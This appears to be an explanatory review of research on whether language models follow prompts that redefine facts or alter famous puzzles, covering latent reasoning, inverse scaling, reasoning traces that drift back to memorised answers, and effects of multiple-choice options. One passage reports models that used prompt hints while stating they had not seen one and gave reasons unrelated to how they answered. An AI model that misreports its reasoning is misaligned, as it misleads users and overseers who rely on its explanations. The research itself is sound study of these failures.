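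Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested newer models on combinations of real facts. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall 86 and then look up radon, without writing the 86 down. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5% on any type of question in the set. GPT-4 got 10% of two-step questions and 4% of three-step questions right. Later models did much better, especially when Greenblatt put filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer:

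| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

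Filler helped here, although it was useless in the rotation task. According to He and colleagues, filler lets a network do more computation in parallel but adds no sequential layers, so it can help only with work that can be done in parallel. Recalling facts may be partly parallel work. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler. A short-answer format can therefore hurt performance less than it first appears to, if the prompt is long enough to allow more computation.

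Adding facts together was easier than chaining them. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly added uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts. A harder question, which needs one more lookup after the addition, asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times, while Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it. Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so these figures are a lower bound on what current models can do.

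Another of Greenblatt's tests is closest to the π question because it put the facts in the prompt. He gave Opus 4.5 a table for each step, such as a list of Nobel laureates by year, so that the model could solve the problem by matching text. With the tables and the question repeated, it answered all two-step and three-step questions correctly and more than 75% of four-step ones. So a capable model can find a value in the prompt and use it to find another before writing any tokens. It should easily be able to read off the first digit of 462.

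However, the tables were accurate, so they agreed with anything the model remembered. Greenblatt's test shows that a model can use the prompt without writing intermediate steps, but not that it will do so when it remembers a different answer.

### Redefine and Memo Trap

Two tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize involve a real conflict between the instructions and the usual answer, and require the model to answer immediately. One of them, Redefine, is the source of the π question and also contains other changes of meaning. One item tells the model to treat a number as text and do no computation, then asks for the first digit of 998+109. Following the instructions gives 9, but the usual answer is 1, since the sum is 1,107.

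Memo Trap, by Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu, has 936 items built mostly on well-known phrases. One item is an instruction to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy", followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The two options are "heavy" and the memorised "fonder".

Memo Trap uses the same two-option scoring as Redefine, and larger models tended to do worse on both tasks. McKenzie and colleagues report that in every model family, the largest model scored lower on Redefine than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above 50%, and in more than half of the families the largest scored at or below it. On Memo Trap, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. Training models to follow instructions didn't reliably help. In a third task, which asks models to copy a sentence exactly, including its mistake, the decline with size was steeper in two families trained this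 way.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM at four sizes, from 1 billion to 540 billion weights. They used the original prompt, then added one solved example, then added written reasoning to that example so that the model would reason too. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Task and prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
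| Redefine, original prompt | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine, one example | 69.3 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Redefine, example with reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
| Memo Trap, original prompt | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Memo Trap, one example | 55.1 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| Memo Trap, example with reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |

Every wrong answer to these two-option questions is the memorised one, so the largest PaLM's 56% error rate on the original Redefine prompt is also its anchoring rate. Adding one solved example, the one about 998+109, lowered the rate to 35%, although the model still wrote nothing before its answer. Much of the problem therefore had a cause other than missing steps. The example presumably made clear that the unusual reading was intended.

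Written reasoning raised the largest model's accuracy by another 6 points on Redefine and 17 on Memo Trap. These gains are harder to interpret because the scoring also changed. Wei and colleagues let the model generate text and required its final answer to match the correct one exactly, so a wrong answer no longer had to be the memorised one. We therefore can't infer from the smallest PaLM's 4.5% on Memo Trap that it gave the memorised ending 95.5% of the time. The researchers attributed its low scores to its limited ability to reason in writing. Only the rows without reasoning give an anchoring rate as well as accuracy.

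Small models' good scores on the original prompts may not mean much either. The Memo Trap prompt contains "heavy" but not "fonder", so a model that tends to repeat words from its prompt would do well without understanding the instruction. The smallest Pythia model appeared to repeat prompt words in the tests on capitals.

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and many were base models with no training as assistants. Stringli and colleagues provide a newer test of the same kind, using redefined constants and units. The section on multiple choice covers its results.

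### Instructions to be brief

Many users ask for a brief response without asking for the answer alone. A 50-word limit leaves room to repeat an instruction and work through a few steps, so it may not have the same effect as a short-answer format.

Hakim (2026) argues in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* that brevity can even improve accuracy. He first tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. He then gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models with three kinds of prompt. The control prompt set no length limit. The brief prompt allowed under 50 words for mathematics, 10 words for reading comprehension, or a letter and one sentence for multiple choice. The direct prompt asked for the answer alone.

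The large models got 40.2% right with the control prompt, 66.5% with the brief one and 61.7% with the direct one. The small models got 84.4% with the control prompt, 3 points less with the brief one and about 70% with the direct one. Hakim argues that large models write too much and introduce errors as they go. He checked 100 of their failures by hand and classed 41% to 82% of them, depending on the benchmark, as long but faulty reasoning.

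The size of the gain is doubtful. Hakim chose the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them with the control prompt. Some of those failures will have been due to chance with that wording, so almost any new wording would have raised the score. He also notes that the four large models were especially prone to long answers, and describes his estimate of how far brevity closes the gap as an upper bound.

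The other problem is the scoring. In the multiple-choice tests, the control prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer:", while the brief and direct prompts asked for a letter. The scorer marked any reply without a letter wrong. A large model that wrote out the correct option in words could therefore have failed under the control prompt and passed under the others, with no change in its reasoning.

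The results by benchmark fit this explanation fairly well. The last two columns show how many points the small models were ahead, with a minus sign where the large ones led:

| Benchmark | Problems | Answer form set by the control prompt | Lead, control | Lead, brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 28 | None | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | None | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science) | 11 | None | 27.3 | −15.9 |
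| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 13 | None | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 34 | "Yes" or "No" only | 23.5 | 24.3 |

The gap didn't shrink on BoolQ, the one benchmark where the control prompt already fixed the form of the answer. Hakim suggests that reading comprehension needs the elaboration that brevity removes, but the BoolQ control prompt was already stricter than the brief one, which allowed the model to add a reason. GSM8K is better evidence for his view because its answers are numbers, so a missing letter can't explain the change, though it contributes only 13 problems. He also checked 200 random replies and found that the scorer had read 98.5% of them correctly. This is good evidence that the scoring was accurate across the whole set, but weaker evidence about the problems he had selected for their poor scores.

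The direct prompt also shortened answers less than its wording suggests. The large models' median reply was 57 tokens long, compared with 78 for the brief prompt and 197 for the control. Many of these models must have kept explaining after Hakim told them not to, so the 61.7% doesn't show what they can do with no written steps. None of the benchmarks tested prompts that conflict with memorised facts, either, so we can't infer anything about the anchoring rate from a change in accuracy here.

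Brevity is more clearly a risk when the problem needs many steps. In the rotation task, He and colleagues cut off the Qwen3 models' reasoning after a set number of tokens and made them answer. The reasoning began to help only when the limit reached 512 tokens. At Hakim's conversion rate of 1.3 tokens per word, a 50-word answer is about 65 tokens long. A model told its limit in advance could use the space better than one interrupted midway, but it would still need room to write out every orientation it couldn't compute in a single pass.

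## When longer reasoning returns to the memorised answer

Written reasoning lets a model repeat an instruction and apply it, but it can also lead the model back to the memorised answer. The model may treat an unusual premise as a mistake and replace it with the familiar one. It may stop following a simple instruction while working on the rest of the task. Or it may be biased towards an answer from the start and generate reasons that support it.

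### The infertile rabbits

The puzzle behind the Fibonacci numbers starts with one newborn pair of rabbits. Each pair begins to breed at two months old and adds a new pair every month, so the twelfth month has 144 pairs. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) made the first pair "permanently infertile", so there is only ever one pair. A model without extended thinking correctly answered that the population stays constant. A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, took the phrase to mean "temporarily infertile", and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

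The table shows how such a trace might run. The wording is invented, but line 3 is the step that Jang and colleagues report.

| Line | Text of the trace | Relation to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pair is permanently infertile. | Repeats the condition |
| 2 | It never breeds, so month 12 has 1 pair. | Correct answer |
| 3 | That is too trivial, so the puzzle must mean temporarily infertile. | Replaces the condition |
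| 4 | Pairs breed from two months old: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. | Correct for the original puzzle |
| 5 | Month 12 has 144 pairs. | Memorised answer |

The trace departs from the prompt at line 3. The arithmetic after that is correct, so checking the calculation would not reveal the error. The model would have produced the right answer if the format had stopped it after line 2.

The effect of a trace's length depends on whether the model can return to the prompt's stated condition after swapping it for the familiar one. Suppose each paragraph has a 2% chance of making that swap (these numbers are invented too). If the model never swaps back, only 36% of traces still follow the prompt after 50 paragraphs. If each later paragraph has a 6% chance of restoring the condition, the share settles near 6 / (2 + 6), or 75%, however long the trace gets.

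Recovery rates vary by task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that thinking models recovered from 41% of detected failures on MATH-500, compared with 18% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. On LogiQA2, which the paper describes as a pattern-matching task, the ordinary models recovered more often and were more accurate (58.4% compared with 54.1%). Neither test makes the prompt conflict with a memorised answer, so these figures describe recovery from errors in general.

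### The same model with thinking on and off

Jang and colleagues built 164 altered problems, 84 from mathematics competitions and benchmarks and 80 based on ten classic puzzles. Many of the altered puzzles are very easy. One asks how to measure 3 gallons with a set of jugs that includes a 3-gallon jug. The researchers compared ordinary models with reasoning models, including four models that can switch extended thinking on or off. They told all of them to reason step by step, so the comparison is between shorter and longer reasoning, and not between a short answer and reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the four switchable models:

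| Model | Puzzles, thinking off | Puzzles, thinking on | Altered AIME, thinking off | Altered AIME, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68 | 37 | 43 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65 | 38 | 43 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73 | 53 | 51 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 66 | 52 | 46 |

The puzzle scores fell steeply in three of the models and not at all in Gemini. On the AIME problems, the margins of error are 5 to 8 points, so only the two Qwen models show a clear drop.

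The Qwen models' replies generally reflected the altered condition in the puzzles at first, but with thinking on, Qwen3-32B usually abandoned it later. A second language model judged whether the first 15 paragraphs of each reply reflected the condition. Turning thinking on raised the share of Qwen3-32B's replies that did from 84% to 96%, but accuracy among those replies fell from 74% to 38%.

Sometimes the model reinterpreted the wording, as with the rabbits, or treated it as a possible user error. For example, one prompt stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and the model treated this as a typo. In other cases, the model used only part of the instructions.

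The researchers also compared every paragraph of a trace with reference solutions to the original and the altered problem. Accuracy barely changed until about 40% of paragraphs were closer to the original solution, and then it dropped sharply. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, that share grew as the trace went on. This is good evidence of a drift towards a memorised method. But the researchers scored final answers only as right or wrong, so the table doesn't give anchoring rates.

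Some of the answer keys are also wrong. One problem asks when (x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) equals 2, and its key gives 3 and −1, although −1 turns the fraction into 0/0. Another asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def) / ghi, where the letters stand for the numbers 1 to 9 and a to f are consecutive. The key gives 1/36, but (1·5·6 − 2·3·4) / (7·8·9) is 1/84. A model that reasoned long enough to find the right answer would be marked wrong. The puzzles are therefore better evidence than the mathematics problems, even though 80 variations on ten puzzles are not 80 independent tests.

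### Distractors and famous paradoxes

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, varied the length of reasoning in nine models. In one set-up, they told the model how many tokens to use. In the other, they did not specify a number, collected five replies to each question and ranked them by length.

Their simplest task describes an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematics, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest replies to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. These errors come from material in the prompt, so they don't show models returning to a memorised answer.

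Another version of the task, which words a trivial question like a famous paradox, comes closer to showing a return to the memorised answer. One prompt gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, and then asks for the number of rooms. The answer is 1, because the prompt mentions only one room. Claude Opus 4 and R1 did worse when told to reason for longer. In the traces, the models typically named the paradox first and then tried its complicated solution. Adding distractors made o3 more accurate, apparently because they hid the resemblance to the paradox. In these cases, the models returned to a memorised method, though not necessarily to a memorised answer.

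The ranking by length doesn't show whether long traces cause confusion or result from it. On a set of logic-grid puzzles, longer replies were less accurate in all nine models when the models chose the length, but several models improved when the researchers asked for more reasoning. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), also notes that wrong answers often come with longer chains of thought than right ones.

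Longer reasoning can also lead a model away from a sound prior. Gema and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to predict students' grades. At first it relied mainly on study hours, the best predictor. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse.

### Losing a simple instruction

A model can also break an instruction without disputing it. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on IFEval, which has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Asking for chain of thought lowered the scores of 13 models. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. On ComplexBench, which combines several dependent requirements, every model lost accuracy.

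The researchers read the affected replies and found that some models had planned the content at length but ignored the word limit. Others had added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English explanation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

Li and colleagues also measured how much weight the attention heads gave to the words stating the requirements while the model wrote its answer. The weight was usually lower after reasoning. In the small Qwen model they examined most closely, it fell further in cases where reasoning had made the answer worse. They found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and success, so the cause may not be that a long trace crowds out the instruction. Even a short trace may be enough to shift attention.

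Most of these requirements don't contradict anything the model has memorised, so the losses don't measure anchoring. Reasoning tended to help when a rule went against the model's writing habits, such as a ban on the final full stop or a requirement to use the letter q six times. Those rules are the closest in the study to redefining π.

### Reasons for an answer already favoured

A model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it reached its answer. The classic demonstration is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman (2023). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) summarises this early work as showing that hints in the prompt shifted models towards a particular answer, but their reasoning never mentioned the hints. Later research found reasoning models that used a hint but wrote that they had not seen one.

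Researchers dispute how much this reveals about the reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The bias in these experiments also came from the prompt, not from training. A memorised answer could bias the model in the same way, so that it favours 3 and then explains that π is 3.14159, but the hint experiments don't test this.

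In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested memorised tricks more directly by removing the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so the days add up without the trick. The prompt asked for an answer and then a one-sentence explanation, so any visible reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

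Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the real ones (50.5%). About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles, or roughly 45% of all their replies to those riddles, involved looking for a trick that wasn't there. The anchoring rate could be lower, because a model can look for a trick without giving the original riddle's answer. But memory clearly played a part, since the better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

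These failures occurred without a long reasoning trace. Extended thinking can make a model more likely to return to the memorised answer, as it did with Qwen3, but a model can also give that answer immediately and explain it afterwards.

### Results from newer models

The 2026 studies don't repeat Jang and colleagues' experiment on newer models, though some test models with thinking on and off. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking raised the average score by 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. The effect varied widely by type of question. Claude gained 20 points on a category called "default assumption hijack", which seems to cover questions where a familiar assumption misleads, but thinking lowered scores in several other categories. The paper suggests that the models second-guessed a correct first answer or invented reasons for a wrong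 one.

*SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. With one solved example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 90% without thinking and 82% with it. Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way. These results show that thinking can lower accuracy, but they don't show that it leads back to memorised answers, because they measure only accuracy on ordinary tasks.

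Language models were still answering familiar riddles instead of the ones in their prompts in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main exception, as it usually recognised that an altered riddle had no trick. Fascendini and colleagues report using no extended thinking with any model, but they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen. Users couldn't turn off reasoning in the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, so hidden reasoning might explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's better result. It remains unclear whether thinking still makes the newest models rewrite a premise they would otherwise accept.

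### Shorter traces, hints and selective reasoning

The obvious remedy is to stop the model before it talks itself out of the right answer. Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's thinking after a set number of tokens and made it answer. They also tried three hints, added to the start of its response, which told it that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions as written. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

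| Setting | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH-500 | Original MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 30 | 73 | 31 | 86 |
| 2,000 tokens | 51 | 29 | 42 | 68 |
| 6,000 tokens | 40 | 50 | 34 | 81 |
| No limit, most effective hint | 43 | 76 | 41 | 86 |

A tight length limit helped on the altered problems but greatly reduced accuracy on the original AIME problems, which need long working. The best hint gave more than half of the benefit with no apparent downside, though the model still failed more than half of the altered problems. The improvement makes sense if the model had been treating the altered conditions as mistakes. That would also make its original behaviour more reasonable, since a user who had mistyped a famous problem would want the model to notice.

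Less reasoning didn't help every model. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27% on the altered MATH-500 problems at low effort and 39% at high effort.

Li and colleagues asked models to review their own replies. On IFEval, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 58% with chain of thought to 74%, above the 64% it scored without reasoning. But on the harder ComplexBench, this lowered the scores of 10 of 14 models.

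A separate classifier that decided when to use reasoning was more reliable, but each model needs its own. It raised Llama-3-8B's IFEval score from 59% to 70%, still below the 75% the model had scored without reasoning. Worked examples helped some models but cut Llama-3.1-70B's score from 77% to 45%. In Gema and colleagues' grading task, however, examples of real students and their grades largely stopped longer reasoning from doing harm.

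*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found models reasoning backwards from a list of answers in questions about what other people believe or intend. Making the model work out its own answer before matching it to an option reduced the problem.

### When free text helps the instruction

Free text is most likely to help when the prompt states the change explicitly and the model has to use it. "Redefine π as 462" leaves little doubt that the user means it. When Gema and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks with different amounts of reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 improved on Redefine as reasoning grew longer, while o3 and o4-mini stayed about the same. On Memo Trap, the two OpenAI models improved. Claude became less accurate when thinking was turned on, but longer reasoning did not reduce its accuracy further.

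Reasoning can also help with altered puzzles if working through the new conditions takes some effort. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variations on 25 familiar puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 60% of them, and GPT-4o, which doesn't use extended thinking, solved 30%. GPT-4o solved only three puzzles that o3 did not. These are different models, so extended thinking may not explain the whole gap, but the result would be surprising if long reasoning generally led models back to memorised solutions.

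A model answering in free text is more likely to return to the memorised answer when the change is a single word inside a famous problem, the literal answer looks too easy, and the model can keep reasoning long after finding it. The rabbit puzzle meets all of these conditions. The question about π could meet them too if the user mentioned in passing that π is 462 instead of redefining the symbol. A model with room to reason might then treat 462 as the user's mistake and answer 3.

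## Multiple choice and the effect of visible options

A multiple-choice question shows the model the correct answer alongside wrong ones, called distractors. This makes ordinary questions easier. But when the prompt has redefined something, one of the distractors is often the memorised answer, and the model reads it just before replying.

### What a list of options adds

Suppose a prompt sets π to 462, asks for π times 3, and offers 9.42, 154, 1,386 and 4,620. The options let a model recognise 1,386 as the answer, whereas in free text it would have to produce the number itself. The model can also rule out 154, which comes from dividing instead of multiplying, and correct an arithmetic error. For example, if it gets 1,286, it can pick 1,386 as the nearest option.

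Options also let a model work backwards. Solving x² + x = 56 takes some algebra, but if the options are 5, 6, 7 and 8, the model can try each one.

Some effects of multiple choice are unrelated to skill. A model may favour a particular letter or position. Because 9.42 is one of the options, a model that overlooks the redefinition will also find its answer listed, and nothing will prompt it to check.

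Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish free text from multiple choice using A(Q), the set of all correct answers to a question Q. In free text, the model has to generate a member of A(Q). In multiple choice, it receives one member of A(Q) and several distractors, and only has to tell them apart.

The paper also reports that models given options usually try to solve the question without them first. If their answer isn't on the list, they try again or go through the options one by one. So leaving 9.42 off the list might make a model reread the prompt, while including it lets the model choose that wrong answer.

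### How much options raise scores

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search on questions about that day's BBC stories. On one day in April 2026, they asked the same questions with five answer options and with none. Across 850 pairs of replies, accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without, depending on which of three language models graded the free-text answers. Accuracy fell by between 11 points (Gemini 3 Pro) and 22 points (GPT-4o mini), but the ranking of the six chatbots stayed the same.

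The loss was larger on medical exams. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 12 models on 2,576 exam questions, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Google's two MedGemma models, which specialise in medicine, lost the most, at 38 and 40 points. Showing the options also reduced the measured lead of each company's larger model over its smaller one from 13 points to 10.

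Not all of this gap comes from shortcuts. Many exam questions rely on the options to show what kind of answer the examiner wants, and Nananukul and Kejriwal kept these questions in their free-text test. The models also processed about three times as many tokens per question in the multiple-choice test, prompt and reply combined, so the two tests may have differed in more than the options. Chandak and colleagues had people remove questions that were too vague to answer without options or had several right answers, which left less than half of the original set. On the remaining questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, models still lost more than 20 points without options.

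Calculations avoid most of the vagueness. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, used 670 problems about the atmosphere. In one test the model chose from four options, and in the other it wrote a program to compute the answer. They corrected the multiple-choice scores for lucky guesses with the formula (p − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4), where p is the raw accuracy. They also accepted computed answers within 20% of the key, so that near misses wouldn't count against the models. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the three models they ran both ways:

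| Model | Options, raw | Options, corrected | Computed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5 | 92.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.1 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 73.5 | 53.0 |

Showing answer options raised scores by 20 to 39 points across six models, even after these corrections. Removing problems with defective answer keys reduced the gap to between 12 and 27 points. GPT-5.5 did worse than DeepSeek with options but better without them.

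In their replies, models often reached the same wrong value in both tests, but when they were given options, they could still get the right answer by picking the nearest one. In the clearest cases, they wrote that their result wasn't on the list. Having to write a program may explain part of the gap for weak models, but stronger models did about equally well in code and in prose on a separate set of problems.

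None of these tests had a prompt that contradicted a memorised answer, so they measure only accuracy. The news questions covered events after the model's training, so they also show that options can raise scores when the model has no memorised answer.

### Answering without the question

*Artifacts or Abduction?* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) showed that models can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. A model can do this by spotting a cue, such as one option being unlike the others, or by inferring the question from the options.

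Chandak and colleagues measured how strong the cues are. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it hadn't seen:

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options alone |
|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag (everyday events) | 25% | 93% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
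| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 10% | 41% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 10% | 34% |

Attempts to fix the problem haven't always worked. TruthfulQA cut its options to two after other researchers found that picking the odd one out scored well, but the trained model still scored 83%. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up version of an older test, HellaSwag, on which the trained model scored only 87%. MMLU-Pro has ten options instead of MMLU's four, but a language model wrote many of the extra distractors, and these seem easier to tell from real answers.

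These figures show that the cues exist, but ordinary models may not use them. When Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B with only the options from MMLU-Pro, without training it for the task, it scored 23%. A model may also not use the cues when it is given the question. According to *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), reasoning models beat chance from the options alone, but much longer reasoning doesn't improve their scores much. Training a model to reason helped more when the question was included.

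Models may also answer correctly because they remember the test itself. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the options and asked them to write the missing question. Qwen 3.7 Plus produced a matching question 27% of the time, and the weakest model did so 9% of the time. The models may have recalled these questions or inferred them from distinctive options, but either explanation accounts for only a small part of the scores. For every model, the largest group of questions, at 56% to 71% of the total, was those it answered correctly but couldn't reconstruct.

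On conflict questions, a model that looked only at the options would usually choose the memorised answer. If the options include 510 million and 75 billion square kilometres, for example, the model might recognise 510 million as the surface area of the Earth. The options don't show that the prompt has set π to 462, which makes 75 billion the answer.

### Letters and positions

A model's answer can also depend on the order of the options. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, asked four models 1,140 MMLU questions and rotated the options so that each one appeared in every position. They called an answer flipped if the model didn't choose the same option in every rotation:

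| Model | Accuracy | Flipped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 55% |

Flips were less common on easier school science questions, at 6% to 30%. All four models are small or older, so the strongest current models may be more stable.

A model's answers can flip even if it doesn't prefer a certain letter. Hanna and Feng measured letter preference separately, by comparing a model's accuracy when the correct answer was at A, B, C or D. Llama's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across the four positions. This fell to 0.8 when they told Llama to reason before answering, but 53% of its answers still flipped. The remaining flips seem to come from unstable answers that don't favour any one position.

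Even an apparent preference for certain letters can come from the questions. Some MMLU questions have an option such as "all of the above", and when such an option is correct, it's nearly always option D. A model that handles these questions badly will look as if it avoids D.

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, fitted a statistical model to the choices of 189 language models on 31,554 questions. Its main part makes the probability of an option proportional to

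exp(s(aθ + c + d))

Here θ is the language model's ability, c is the option's general appeal, and a is how much that appeal grows with ability. Preference for the option's position is d, and s controls how sharply the language model's probabilities favour one option. On questions too hard for the language model, the probabilities given by the formula move towards a fixed pattern of guessing.

Leaving out d barely reduced the share of choices the formula predicted correctly, from 70.7% to 70.6%, though the guessing pattern also depends on position and may have accounted for some of d's effect. The content of the wrong options was much more informative. Fei and colleagues could rank the language models almost as well from their wrong choices alone as from all the data (rank correlation 0.94), so a model that gets a question wrong is far from picking at random.

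An anchoring rate based on a few questions, with the options in one fixed order, could easily be off by several points. Rotating the options would help, because the memorised answer would then appear equally often in each position.

### Redefined constants with and without options

Stringli and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether options increase anchoring. They redefined 15 constants, including π, the speed of light and zero, and 16 units, such as the minute and the kilogram. They tested 19 models, the newest of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the Llama, Mistral, Claude, Command and Titan families.

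Some prompts gave a constant a new number, which for π was 4.5, 500 or −10. Others replaced it with another constant, which the researchers call swapping, although the other constant keeps its value. For example, π became the golden ratio or, in a harder version, Planck's constant (about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴). The easiest questions mostly asked for a first digit. Harder ones asked for a simple operation, such as π times 3, and the hardest needed several steps, such as calculating the surface area of the Earth. Each multiple-choice question had four options, including the answer that was right before the redefinition.

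The effect was clearest in two Llama models, on the hardest questions after the harder swaps. Adding options raised the anchoring rate from 33% to 73% for Llama 70B and from 53% to 93% for Llama 405B. The smallest Llama stayed at 20%.

The average effect was smaller. The table shows anchoring rates averaged over all 19 models for the two hardest kinds of redefinition:

| Question | Unrealistic number, free text | Unrealistic number, options | Harder swap, free text | Harder swap, options |
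|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit or similar | 15% | 16% | 34% | 33% |
| Simple operation | 12% | 15% | 22% | 28% |
| Several steps | 20% | 37% | 37% | 47% |

On the easiest questions, which most resemble our question about the first digit of π, options made almost no difference on average. The increase was mainly in questions that need several steps.

Each model answered only 15 questions per cell, so both of the large Llama increases amount to six questions. After the harder swaps, the anchoring rate on the hardest questions rose in 11 models, fell in 6 and stayed the same in 2. If options had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time. The results for unrealistic numbers are more convincing, since the rate rose in 15 models and fell in 2, but related models answering the same questions aren't independent tests.

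Options also increased anchoring on questions about units. On the hardest questions, the average anchoring rate rose from 14% to 32% for one kind of redefinition and from 10% to 29% for another. In both cases, the rate rose in 16 of the 19 models. Anchoring increased even on the easiest unit questions, such as how many seconds there are in two minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no memorised answers to these unit questions, with or without options.

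### Guessing and room for working

A model that guesses among four options will pick the memorised answer a quarter of the time, and Stringli and colleagues note that this makes the multiple-choice rates harder to interpret. We can work out how much guessing could explain. Suppose a model anchors on a share M of questions in free text, and guesses on all the others once it has options. Its expected anchoring rate is then

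M + (1 − M) / 4

For the average model on the hardest swapped questions, M is 37%, so guessing could raise the rate to 53%. The actual rate was 47%, so guessing could account for the entire average increase. The same is true of the averages for unrealistic numbers and for units.

Guessing is a poor explanation for the increase in the two large Llama models. It would take Llama 70B to 50% and Llama 405B to 65%, well below the 73% and 93% they reached. Refusals don't explain the increase either. With refusals excluded, the rate still rose from 36% to 73% for Llama 70B and from 57% to 93% for Llama 405B.

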